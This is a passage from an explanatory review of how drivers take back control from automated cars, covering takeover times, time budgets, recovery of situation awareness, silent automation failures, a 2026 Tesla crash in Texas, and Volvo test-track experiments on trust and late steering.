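| 5 s | 167 m | 29% | Nearly all |
| 7 s | 233 m | 8% | 76% |
| 10 s | 333 m | 1% | 16% |
| 15 s | 500 m | Under 0.1% | Under 1% |

All these percentages are illustrative rather than measured. The drivers in the study were in light traffic with little urgency, so many would probably have acted sooner if a crash had been 7 seconds away. The figures for short time budgets are therefore probably too pessimistic.

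The estimated share of very slow drivers also depends on the assumed distribution. A normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation puts 7 per cent of drivers beyond 7 seconds, about the same as the lognormal, but only 0.1 per cent beyond 10 seconds, about a tenth of the lognormal figure. An experiment with a few dozen people can't show which distribution is right beyond 10 seconds, because it would probably include at most one driver that slow.

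Published averages also leave out the people who matter most, those who never respond, because they have no takeover time to report. Zhang and colleagues note that crashes may come from extremes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and warn against using their averages to decide what time budget is safe. They also found that the average and the standard deviation rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so a condition that slows the typical driver, such as holding a tablet, probably also makes takeover times vary more between drivers.

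### How much time should the car allow?

Researchers have tested several fixed time budgets and recommended one. Liang and colleagues list eleven such experiments, whose recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations vary partly with speed, since a 7-second budget that suits a car at 100 to 130 km/h seemed too long at 80 km/h in one study. They also depend on what the researchers valued. One team thought 10 seconds an acceptable balance of safety and efficiency, while another, not on the list, found that older people preferred 45 seconds over 15.

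The experiments also tested different budgets, and this difference probably matters most. In eight of the eleven, the recommended budget is at least as long as the longest one tested. If drivers do better with 7 seconds than with 4, then 4 is too short, but 7 may also be too short because drivers might do better still with 10.

Liang and colleagues think no fixed budget can suit everyone, and propose that the car should work out a budget for each takeover:

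time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is time the designer adds for the manoeuvre itself and for errors in the prediction. The car would base its prediction on factors such as the traffic, where the driver is looking, and whether her hands are free. Liang and colleagues average the results of ten of the experiments and get a takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of 6.00 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. But they calculated each buffer by subtracting the takeover time from the recommended budget, so the buffers have the same weakness as the budgets. The study that recommended 15 seconds has a buffer of almost 12 seconds, and without it the average drops to 5.3.

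Predicting a takeover time before setting the time budget is also difficult because the budget changes the takeover time. If the car predicts 3 seconds and allows 9, a driver who sees no urgency may take 4. The buffer can cover a delay of a second or two, but Liang and colleagues accept that a full model would have to treat the takeover time, the budget and the outcome together.

One hypothesis is that the quality of a takeover follows an inverted U as drivers are given more time to respond. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time lets them look around, which makes the takeover safer and more comfortable. Past a certain point, extra time stops improving safety, and the outcome slowly gets worse because the handover becomes inefficient or the driver mistakes the early request for a false alarm.

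The rising side of this curve has good support, but the falling side is much less certain. Liang and colleagues based the curve on a qualitative reading of the literature and did not fit it to data. Their "outcome" also combines safety with comfort and efficiency, so it could fall while the number of crashes stayed the same. They call for simulator experiments with time budgets from far too short to far too long. These would need to score safety separately, since a carmaker might accept some irritation for fewer collisions but not the reverse.

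A car can't always give its driver enough time to take over. To give 15 seconds' notice at 120 km/h, it has to identify the problem 500 metres ahead. It can do that for a motorway exit or for roadworks on its map. In the BMW experiment, the accident was hidden behind another vehicle until the last 5 or 7 seconds, so a better estimate of how long the driver needed would not have allowed an earlier warning. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors, and radio links that would let vehicles warn each other of hazards ahead.

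## How long do drivers take to regain awareness?

A driver can have her hands on the wheel within two seconds of a takeover request and still know almost nothing about the traffic. Experiments suggest that people need roughly 7 to 12 seconds to work out how many cars are around them and where, and longer to judge the cars' speeds. Steering can take even longer to become steady. Most of these figures come from small studies using simulators or computer monitors, and they depend heavily on how researchers defined recovery.

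### Why the hands come back first

Drivers can take the wheel without knowing anything about the road. The takeover chime prompts a movement they have made thousands of times, and the wheel is always in the same place. Building a picture of the traffic is slower because they have to check the road and each mirror in turn, while remembering what they have already seen.

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, separated the two processes in a Daimler simulator. They analysed 89 drivers who wrote short texts and searched the internet on the car's built-in screen during about 26 minutes of automated driving. The drivers first completed two easy takeovers with 12 seconds' notice. Then the car in front swerved around a broken-down vehicle. The automation sounded a takeover request and began to brake, which left 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before a collision if the driver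 did nothing. A line of cars filled the left lane, so braking was the only safe response.

The researchers grouped the drivers by where they had looked during the minute before the request. The 20 drivers in the "high-risk" group had looked at the road ahead for about 1 per cent of that minute, and their longest spells looking away averaged 44 seconds. The 33 in the "low-risk" group had looked at the road for 13 per cent of the minute, and their longest spells looking away averaged 9 seconds.

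Drivers took the wheel after 1.14 seconds on average, and how much they had looked at the road made no detectable difference to this time. But the high-risk drivers braked after 2.31 seconds, compared with 1.63 seconds for the low-risk drivers. Nine of the 20 high-risk drivers crashed, compared with five of the 33 low-risk drivers. Most of the crashes in the experiment were with cars in the left lane, and only two drivers hit the broken-down vehicle.

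Zeeb and colleagues use the term motor readiness for the point at which a driver is physically able to intervene. They conclude that drivers reach it almost by reflex, and that the time they take to act depends mainly on how long they need to understand the situation. The evidence fits this well, but the drivers chose how often to look up, so the low-risk group may have contained people who handle emergencies better. The difference in crashes across the low-, medium- and high-risk groups also narrowly missed statistical significance. The drivers worked the screen with a knob on the console, whereas a handheld tablet would have slowed their physical response as well.

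A second experiment avoids the problem of self-selection. In *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), the same team studied 79 drivers in non-emergency takeovers, comparing those who were writing an email, reading the news or watching a video with those who had no task. The tasks had no effect on how quickly drivers returned their hands to the wheel, and little or none on when they intervened. But drivers who had been reading or watching a video then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane, a small difference that timing their hands alone would not have revealed.

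### Rebuilding a traffic scene from memory

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested situation awareness without any driving. Thirty-four people, mostly young men from an engineering university, watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway as seen from a car in the middle lane. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars, some of them only in the mirrors. After each clip, the viewers marked on a plan of the road where the other cars had been when the clip ended. They also marked each one as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

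Viewers did better after longer clips, but the benefit ran out sooner for some elements than for others:

| What viewers had to reproduce | Clip length beyond which they did not improve significantly |
|---|---|
| Which lane the cars were in | 3 s |
| How many cars there were | 7 s |
| The overall shape of the layout | 7 s |
| The cars' exact positions | 12 s |
| Whether each car was faster or slower | None: they were still improving at 20 s |

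The 7-second estimate for the number of cars may be too low. Viewers counted better after 20 seconds than after 7, with a moderate effect size of 0.54 (the average improvement divided by how much it varied between viewers). This difference missed the threshold for statistical significance, which the researchers had made strict because they were making 15 comparisons. The effect size between 9 and 20 seconds was only 0.09, so 9 seconds may be a better estimate.

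Judging speed takes longest because a driver has to find a car before she can track it. The viewers' eye movements fit this explanation. In the first few seconds they looked about equally at the road and the mirrors. Later they switched to the mirrors less often and looked more at the road.

The speeds in the clips were also hard to tell apart, because no car was more than 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h) faster or slower than the viewer's. A car that starts 60 metres behind and closes at 9 km/h looks only 4 per cent wider after one second and 14 per cent wider after three. If it closes at 30 km/h, it looks 16 per cent wider after one second. The driver with the novel would therefore probably need much less than 20 seconds to realise that a fast van was gaining on her, provided she looked in the mirror that showed it.

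Lu and colleagues think their times may be too short for real drivers. Their viewers were alert, had no other task, knew a test was coming, and probably had better spatial skills than most people. But the test demanded more than driving does. A driver who wants to move left doesn't need to remember the exact position of a car two lanes to the right. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt they had seen enough to take over safely. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and the minimum was 3 seconds.

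Drivers in a takeover often act before they have looked around much. Lu and colleagues report that drivers in the BMW experiment looked up after about 0.5 seconds, touched the wheel after 1.5, and scanned a mirror after about 3. The average takeover times were shorter than the time drivers took to scan a mirror, so some drivers probably braked or steered before they had checked one.

### Deciding correctly without remembering why

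The clips in the first experiment contained no danger, which might sharpen people's attention or narrow it when present. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, tested this with 32 students. In some clips, a car had stopped in the viewer's lane, sometimes with other cars blocking the lanes on either side. Viewers first chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, brake, or do nothing, then rebuilt the scene.

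The hazard, a stopped car, narrowed viewers' attention only in the shortest clips. At the end of the one-second clips, 10 per cent of viewers were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was a hazard, compared with 48 per cent when there wasn't. Viewers also placed the cars less accurately when there was a hazard. In clips of 3 seconds or longer, the hazard made no clear difference to what viewers knew.

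When the left lane was blocked and the right was free, viewers chose to swerve right 90 times and left only 4 times. Yet in 31 per cent of those 90 correct responses, the viewer then left the blocking car off the plan when rebuilding the scene. If these viewers had been guessing, far more of them would have swerved into the blocked lane. They may have noticed only that the right lane was clear, which was all they needed to know, or they may have seen the other car and forgotten it by the time they rebuilt the scene. Either way, the rebuilding test probably underestimates what a driver knows when she has to choose.

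Viewers who miscounted or misplaced the cars decided no worse than others (the correlations with correct decisions were 0.01 and −0.07), but those who misjudged speeds tended to choose worse (−0.43). The analysis included only 32 people and many correlations, so this result needs to be replicated. If it holds, speed, which takes the longest to recover, may also matter most for the decision.

*Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* presents a numerical model that estimates a driver's level of awareness from the time since the transition, and checks it against data from an experiment with such clips. It also suggests that a car could monitor awareness by counting the driver's fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second. A model built this way will share the weaknesses of the clip experiments, including their alert viewers and steady traffic.

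### Looking for danger before it appears

Counting cars tests perception. Projection is harder to test, but researchers can check whether drivers look at a latent hazard, a place where danger could emerge, such as a parked lorry that might hide a pedestrian. Drivers have little reason to look there unless they have some idea of what could happen next.

Vlakveld, van Nes and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, put 50 people in a simulator for about 45 minutes. They played a game on a tablet while the car drove, and the car signalled them to take over as it approached each of eight latent hazards. Half had 4 seconds before they had to drive manually and half had 6. An eye tracker recorded whether they looked at each hazard.

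Drivers with 4 seconds looked at 29 per cent of the hazards, or just over two of the eight. Those with 6 seconds looked at 47 per cent, or just under four. Such a large improvement from two more seconds suggests that drivers are learning quickly at this stage. But even the group with more time missed over half the hazards, and because both groups had been using automation, the comparison can't show how many they would have spotted if they had been driving all along.

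*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) compared drivers who drove manually throughout with drivers who had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared. The returning drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect the hazard as reliably as the manual drivers did. This is the most useful benchmark here because it compares returning drivers with ordinary ones instead of with a perfect score. It doesn't show that 8 seconds restores everything an ordinary driver knows, such as the speed of a van behind her.

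Longer notice may help further. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, cite a study by Tan and Zhang in which drivers' awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice. With that much time, a driver can take in the traffic while the car is still steering, rather than dividing her attention between the traffic and the controls.

### When does the driving settle down?

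Researchers can also measure stabilization time, which is how long the driving takes to become steady after a takeover. Like other performance measures, it is only an indirect guide to awareness, since a driver can keep to the centre of her lane without knowing that a van is beside her.

In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people answer trivia questions on a tablet in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa. The car prompted them to take over for events such as roadworks, missing lane markings and a slow vehicle ahead. Drivers took 4.13 seconds on average to take back control by pressing a button or the brake. Their fine steering corrections varied more during the first 30 seconds of manual driving than during the next 30, and their gaze often took 20 seconds or more to return to a normal pattern.

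Schwarz and colleagues infer that drivers may be vulnerable to missing something important for 15 to 25 seconds after taking over, but they did not test this by staging hazards during that period. Part of the delay in gaze recovery could also come from how they calculated it. They measured the share of time spent looking at the road ahead over a running window of 17 seconds, and counted gaze as recovered when that share reached 70 per cent. If the window included time before the takeover, a driver who had been staring at the tablet and then looked only at the road would still need about 12 seconds (0.7 × 17) to reach 70 per cent.

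They based their method partly on a 2014 simulator study by Merat, Jamson and others. They cite it as showing that drivers take around 15 seconds to regain control of a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilize their control completely. The two studies agree fairly well, but they share some measures, so they could also share some errors.

Gruden and colleagues found shorter times in a much larger dataset. They combined two simulator experiments, with 30 and 28 drivers, who took back control 704 times in total on a route through a town. The drivers had been playing a puzzle game on a phone and usually got 5 seconds' warning. The researchers divided the period after each takeover into short windows and treated a measure as stable once its value no longer differed significantly from its value in any later window.

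| Measure | Time to stabilize, from the moment of takeover |
|---|---|
| Share of time looking away from the road | 2 s |
| Pupil size, a sign of mental load | 6 s |
| Variation in steering angle | 8 s |
| Speed | 8 to 10 s |
| Heart rate | More than 10 s |
| Skin conductance, a sign of arousal | Not stable by the end |

The last window began only 12 seconds after the takeover, so this method could not have produced a figure of 30 or 40 seconds. Steering that looked stable at 8 seconds might have kept improving slowly for another half-minute. The gaze result is easier to reconcile with the Iowa result. Drivers look up almost at once, but looking mostly at the road is only the start of a normal gaze pattern, which also includes regular checks of mirrors and instruments.

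Drivers' own judgments of when they are ready to drive fall between the two sets of results. Gruden and colleagues describe three experiments by Kim and others in which drivers said "stable" when they felt fully capable of driving. The average times were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when an accident was on the road ahead than when it was in the oncoming lane. They probably also wait until the car has been steady for a while before saying "stable".

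Some drivers take far longer. In an experiment by another team, led by Zhang, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over. After that long, it is hard to tell whether a driver is still recovering, is tired, or finds the simulator difficult to steer. A period of manual driving before the automation starts would help separate these explanations, because researchers could compare each driver's steering before and after automation.

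The task a driver has been doing may affect which part of the recovery is impaired. According to Gruden and colleagues, Choi and others found that mentally demanding tasks delayed the lane change that resolved the situation, while visually demanding ones made steering less steady afterwards. A driver on a difficult phone call might therefore watch the road throughout and still be slow to decide what to do.

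### Knowing the traffic and having room to think

A driver can understand a scene and still be unable to deal with it. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) compared situation awareness with spare capacity, the difference between what a driver feels able to handle and what the task demands.

In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 drivers each took over from the automation nine times and changed lanes to avoid a crash 7 seconds ahead. The road held 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. Before each takeover request, the drivers did a memory task of varying difficulty, pressing a button when a blue box returned to an earlier position. The researchers estimated awareness and spare capacity from eye movements and from ratings the drivers gave after each takeover.

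They then trained a machine-learning model to predict how each takeover would go. It started with facts about the driver, such as age and driving experience. The researchers added the measures of awareness or spare capacity and recorded how much the prediction error fell:

| What the model predicted | Fall in error with awareness added | Fall in error with spare capacity added |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
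| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | No significant change |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| How risky the takeover felt | 13.0% | 25.9% |

Awareness helped predict the quick, almost automatic responses. Spare capacity predicted takeover time better than awareness did, and adding awareness to a model that already included spare capacity did not significantly improve the prediction. Liang and colleagues also report that spare capacity had more influence on takeover quality overall, including how the drivers steered and braked. This makes sense because the manoeuvre requires a driver to watch a gap, steer into it and control her speed at the same time.

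But awareness and spare capacity overlap in this study. One measure of awareness was the attention a driver had available minus the attention the situation demanded, which is very close to the definition of spare capacity. Drivers also gave their ratings after the event, so someone who had just had a frightening takeover might well report both a high risk and a low capacity to cope, and one rating would then predict the other in a model. The ranking of awareness and spare capacity is therefore less certain than the finding that both carry some information.

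The results are also hard to reconcile with those from the Daimler simulator, where drivers who had hardly looked at the road were no slower to take the wheel. In Delft, frequent glances at the road were associated with faster first responses. But the Delft measure of awareness included how alert drivers felt before the request, and alertness could speed up any response, including one that requires no knowledge of the traffic. The Daimler gaze analysis, for its part, excluded the 27 drivers who were already looking at the road when the request came. To resolve this, researchers would have to control what drivers know before a request while keeping them equally alert, for example by showing the traffic to some drivers and blanking the screen for others.

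### Sleeping drivers and remote operators

A driver who has fallen asleep wakes with no current knowledge of the road and may be slow to acquire it. People are often groggy after waking, and this sleep inertia can last many minutes. The extra 1.19 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found for people with their eyes closed applies only to the first steering or braking input. A woken driver might grab the wheel quickly because the movement is familiar, but still be unable to judge a gap in the traffic. All the clip times come from people who were awake and waiting for the next clip, so they are best treated as a minimum for a driver who was asleep.

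Remote operators, who help driverless cars from a control room over a video link, also start with no awareness of the scene, even when they are fully alert. They may have been helping a different car on another street a moment earlier. The viewers in the clip experiments were in much the same position. They sat at a monitor, felt no motion, and had not seen what led up to the scene. In the 2017 experiment, they heard only a standard motorway sound unrelated to the cars in the clip.

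The clip times may therefore suit remote operators better than they suit drivers, although they are only a rough guide. Trained operators could be faster than students, but a city junction is more complicated than a motorway with six cars at constant speeds, and an operator also has to find out what triggered the car's request for help. If the car has already stopped somewhere safe, 20 seconds of looking around does little harm. An operator who had to steer a moving car within a few seconds would be worse off than the driver with the novel, who can at least feel the car braking and look over her shoulder.

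### Why the times don't add up

The table brings together the main figures for control, awareness and stabilization. They start from different moments, and each depends on its measure.

| Time | Figure | Measure | Starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.14 s | First contact with the wheel (Zeeb and colleagues) | Takeover request |
| Control | 2.72 s | First deliberate input, averaged over 129 studies (Zhang and colleagues) | Takeover request or critical event |
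| Control | 4.13 s | Pressing a button or the brake (Schwarz and colleagues) | Takeover request |
| Awareness | 7 to 9 s | Number of cars (Lu and colleagues) | First sight of the scene |
| Awareness | 12 s | Positions of cars (Lu and colleagues) | First sight of the scene |
| Awareness | 20 s or more | Relative speeds of cars (Lu and colleagues) | First sight of the scene |
| Awareness | At least 8 s | Detecting a latent hazard as well as manual drivers (Samuel and colleagues) | Return of control |
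| Stabilization | 8 to 10 s | Steering and speed (Gruden and colleagues) | Moment of takeover |
| Stabilization | Up to 30 s | Fine steering corrections (Schwarz and colleagues) | Moment of takeover |

The 12 seconds for awareness overlap with both the 3 seconds for control and the 30 for stabilization, so adding them to get 45 seconds overstates the time a driver needs. She starts to take in the traffic as soon as she looks up, while her hands are still moving, and keeps learning about it after she has begun to steer.

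Drivers stabilize the car after they take control, so it can make sense to add the two times within a single study. In the Iowa study, drivers took 4 seconds to take over and up to 30 more to stabilize, for a total of up to about 34 seconds from the request. Gruden and colleagues propose that the car's warning should come early enough to cover both. That would be cautious, because a driver can steer around an obstacle safely before her steering is as smooth as usual. But it could still fail to protect her, because she may be steering steadily without having seen everything she needs to.

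In the invented timeline, the driver with the novel looks up 0.8 seconds after the chime, and her lane closes at 10 seconds. If she learned at the same rate as the viewers of the clips, she would know which lanes the other cars were in after about 4 seconds and how many there were after 8 to 10. She would not know all their positions until nearly 13 seconds, after her lane had ended. But she only needs to find one van, and whether 10 seconds is enough depends largely on how soon she checks that mirror.

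## What happens when the car gives the driver no warning?

A driver who gets a takeover request knows that something is wrong and that the car won't deal with it. In partial automation she often has to work out both for herself, because the car may not have detected the problem. If its sensors miss a stationary object in the lane, it won't warn her. She has to notice the object, decide that the car isn't going to handle it, and brake or steer.

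It is hard for the driver to decide when to step in, because each time adaptive cruise control slows for the vehicle ahead, she sees the gap shrink before the car reacts. If she stepped in every time, there would be little point in using the feature. So she waits to see whether the car will slow, and if it doesn't, she has less time to respond.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses "silent failure" only for a malfunction, and "system limitation" for a situation that the car's manual says it can't handle. The driver gets no warning in either case and may be unable to tell the two apart. The car may also take a wrong action instead of failing to act. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers programmed a simulated car to drift into the oncoming lane on a bend in one scenario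 and to brake for no reason in another. They based its behaviour on test drives with Volkswagen and Tesla systems on a winding country road.

In another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using partial automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than manual drivers. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard forced them to.

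A driver may wait too long to take over because she is wrong about the mode and thinks the car is steering when it isn't. Or she may know which mode is active but wrongly predict what the car will do in it. A clearer display might correct the first mistake, but it would do little for a driver who already knows the automation is on.

### Believing the automation is on

Wilson and colleagues observed drivers of partially automated cars who believed the system was active and handling key parts of the driving when it was off. Banks and colleagues found that some drivers failed to switch features on, or misunderstood how they worked, despite the information on the display. These observations show that drivers can lose track of which mode the car is in, even when there are only a few, but they don't show how often this happens.

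Drivers can lose track of whether the automation is on when they switch it off by accident. Some cars check that the driver is holding the wheel by sensing the force on it, so drivers nudge the wheel from time to time, and too strong a nudge disengages the system. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a driver says it is "very hard to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot" while trying to register that their hands are on the wheel. Another describes the wheel jerking in their hands, which also disengaged the system.

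A driver who nudges the wheel to show she is attentive can therefore turn off the automated steering by accident. If she misses the change on the display, she is in the same position as a pilot whose aircraft has changed mode without a deliberate command, though she at least has her hands on the wheel when it happens.

"On" and "off" are also too few categories, because a driver can override part of what the automation does while the feature is engaged.

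### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving feature had been on. The feature, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is partial automation, so he was responsible for the driving throughout.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary findings on 15 July. Its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) states that the driver had engaged the feature but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a street with a 30 mph limit. This finding is compatible with what the driver told police, although Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in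 crash* (2026) contrasts the two. He could have had the feature on while controlling the speed with his foot.

ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) describes court records from the case. The driver, who was delivering food, said the last thing he remembered was being on a highway in self-driving mode, and that he then "passed out". Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. The car's data showed that the accelerator went all the way down within six seconds and that the brake was not pressed. Investigators found no mechanical fault, but they did find searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid".

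Nothing in the record shows mode confusion, in which a driver thinks the car is managing its speed while his own foot is on the pedal. If this driver was unconscious, he had no belief about the mode. The searches don't explain why the pedal went down that evening. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter. According to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), he had not entered a plea by 16 July, and the NTSB's findings do not establish the probable cause.

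A car's data recorder can show which pedals the driver was pressing, but not which features the driver believed were on. To measure this mode confusion, researchers would need to stop drivers at unexpected moments and ask them which features were on, much as researchers using SAGAT ask about the surrounding traffic.

### Looking straight at the obstacle

The best evidence on wrong predictions comes from test-track experiments that Trent Victor of Volvo Cars and colleagues published in 2018. The drivers knew the automation was on, and nearly all were looking at the road when it failed. Pipkorn and colleagues later reanalysed data from the 76 drivers in two of the experiments, and the figures below come from their paper.

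The drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo SUV that appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. For 30 minutes it followed another car at a constant distance, at up to 70 km/h. The researchers describe the automation as highly reliable. They had told the drivers to supervise it continuously and step in whenever necessary, and had given examples of things it couldn't handle, including objects in the lane. Sixteen drivers got these instructions in writing, and the other 60 had more detailed classroom training.

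A driver who looked away too long or too often got a dashboard reminder to watch the road. If she ignored it, she got stronger reminders that added, for example, a sound or a red icon. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than 5 seconds.

At the end of the half-hour there was an obstacle in the lane, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could see it briefly from the top of a rise before the car in front hid it again. The car in front then swerved around it, and the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, notes that such events are frequent in everyday traffic but still rare enough to surprise drivers.

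The table shows the sequence for drivers who afterwards reported high or low trust in the automation to handle the obstacle. The driver times are medians.

| Time before reaching the obstacle | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 s | The obstacle came into view |
| 8 s | The car in front hid it |
| 7.6 s | High-trust drivers showed surprise |
| 7.3 s | Low-trust drivers showed surprise |
| 3 s | The car in front swerved away |
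| 1.9 s | Low-trust drivers began to steer |
| 1.1 s | High-trust drivers began to steer |

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, almost half never began to steer, and none braked.

Here are the crashes by group. The same 76 drivers appear under each of the three divisions.

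| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Inflatable car in the lane | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Garbage bag in the lane | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Some drivers may have decided that a garbage bag was not worth swerving for. In the experiment that used both obstacles equally often, five of the 30 drivers who met the bag never steered, compared with one of the 30 who met the car. But drivers hit the car just as often as the bag, so this can't be the main explanation. The drivers also knew they were in a study and had test staff in the back seat, so they may have assumed that nothing dangerous would happen.

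The reminders and the training did not prevent the crashes, but all 76 drivers had both, so the data can't show whether more would have crashed without them. This analysis also didn't include people driving the same route by hand. The obstacle was avoidable, since 55 drivers avoided it, but some manual drivers might have hit it too.

### Do hands on the wheel help?

Drivers who had to keep a hand on the wheel did not start steering sooner than drivers who were free to let go, even though holding the wheel should save some time. Each group had 30 drivers, all with the same training. In the group that had to keep hold, 28 had a hand on the wheel more than 13 seconds before the obstacle. That group began to steer a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

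These drivers were waiting for the car to act, and they could do that with their hands on the wheel, so the time needed to move their hands there evidently didn't cause the delay.

The result may not apply to every kind of failure. A driver who is holding the wheel when the car suddenly steers the wrong way may correct the steering by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and others in which the car silently drifted out of its lane. More drivers intervened successfully when those who ignored reminders to look at the road were then required to put their hands on the wheel. Having to hold the wheel may also keep a driver from picking up her phone. Pipkorn (2022) adds in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* that requiring drivers to apply some force to the wheel, instead of just resting their hands on it, might give a different result.

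### How much does trust explain?

Every driver who crashed reported high trust, and 95 per cent of them said they had expected the car to act. Low-trust drivers started steering 0.8 seconds earlier than high-trust drivers, and a car at 70 km/h travels about 16 metres in that time. They did not simply spot the obstacle sooner, because both groups showed surprise at about the same time.

But the researchers asked about trust only after drivers had encountered the obstacle. Drivers who had just hit a parked car had a good reason to say they were relying on the automation, and those who had just swerved may have remembered trusting it less than they did. Among drivers who avoided the obstacle, those with high trust acted only slightly later than those with low trust. Most of the overall delay linked to high trust therefore seems to come from the drivers who crashed, whose ratings are the most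 likely to have been affected by the outcome. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link as an association, not as proof that trust caused the crashes.

Behaviour recorded before the obstacle appeared doesn't have this problem. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), Tivesten, Victor and colleagues examined the complete drives of 54 participants from the same experiments and linked crashing to three patterns: looking at the road ahead too little, fixing the gaze too narrowly on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to attention reminders. Looking too little was the most common, seen in 70 per cent of those who crashed. A driver could thus be watching the obstacle in the final seconds and still crash because of how she had behaved over the previous half-hour.

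In Pipkorn's thesis, other drivers met the same event with a warning. They were using automation that needed no supervision, and they received a takeover request either 18 or 9 seconds before they would reach the obstacle. None of them crashed. The request made it clear that the driver had to act, which the supervising drivers had misunderstood. Carmakers can't rely on a chime to fix partial automation, though, because a car can only warn of an obstacle that it has detected. All the drivers in the thesis, including the 76, were Volvo employees. None worked on automated driving, but they may have trusted a Volvo more than other people would.

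### When a driver stops waiting

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the late responses with predictive processing. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and when the input differs from the prediction, a person either revises the prediction or acts to remove the difference.

A driver closing on another vehicle relies mainly on looming, the growth of the vehicle's image as it gets nearer. When driving by hand, she brakes when she sees more looming than she expects. If she trusts the automation, she expects the image to grow for a while before the car brakes, so the same growth doesn't seem wrong. This fits an earlier experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and others, in which drivers whose adaptive cruise control failed without warning behind a braking car braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect help.

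A simplified example shows how large the delay could be. Two drivers in partially automated cars approach a stopped vehicle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and first see it 120 metres ahead. Their cars will not brake for it. The width of its image is roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance, so at speed v the image grows at a relative rate of v/d. That is 17 per cent per second at 120 metres and 33 per cent per second at 60. Each driver adds up the growth that exceeds what she expects:

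E = ∫ (v/d − p) dt

E is her accumulated evidence that something is wrong, and p is the rate of growth she expects. She starts accumulating evidence once v/d exceeds p, and brakes when E reaches 0.3. The wary driver expects no help from the car, so her p is 0. The trusting driver has often seen her car wait until it was 3 seconds from a vehicle before braking, so her p is 1/3 per second. The last column shows what happens if a warning sounds at 80 metres and she stops expecting the car to act.

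| | Wary driver | Trusting driver | Trusting driver with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence starts to build at | 120 m | 60 m | 80 m |
| She brakes at | 89 m | 25 m | 59 m |
| Time left when she brakes | 4.4 s | 1.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Result, braking at 7 m/s² | Stops 60 m short | Hits the vehicle at 27 km/h | Stops 31 m short |

Both drivers look at the same vehicle for the whole approach and need the same amount of evidence before braking, so the trusting driver brakes more than 3 seconds later only because she expects her car to brake first. The threshold and the expected rates are invented, and the calculation ignores the time it takes to move a foot to the brake.

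Pipkorn and colleagues used the theory to interpret their results afterwards and did not fit a model like this to the drivers' response times. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of the delay but doesn't test whether the theory predicts its size. The theory also doesn't easily explain why 21 of the 46 high-trust drivers crashed and 25 did not, since all of them supposedly expected much the same from the car. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that those who crashed may have been following the general situation without making any moment-to-moment prediction about looming, so the obstacle had no prediction to contradict. That is possible, but the theory is difficult to refute if it can attribute a late response either to a wrong prediction or to the lack of one.

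Another possible explanation is that automation makes drivers build up evidence more slowly, whatever they expect. If the wary driver in the example built up evidence from looming at half the rate, she would brake at 66 metres instead of 89. Either explanation could account for a late response, but researchers could tell the two apart by changing what drivers expect while keeping the length of the automated drive the same.

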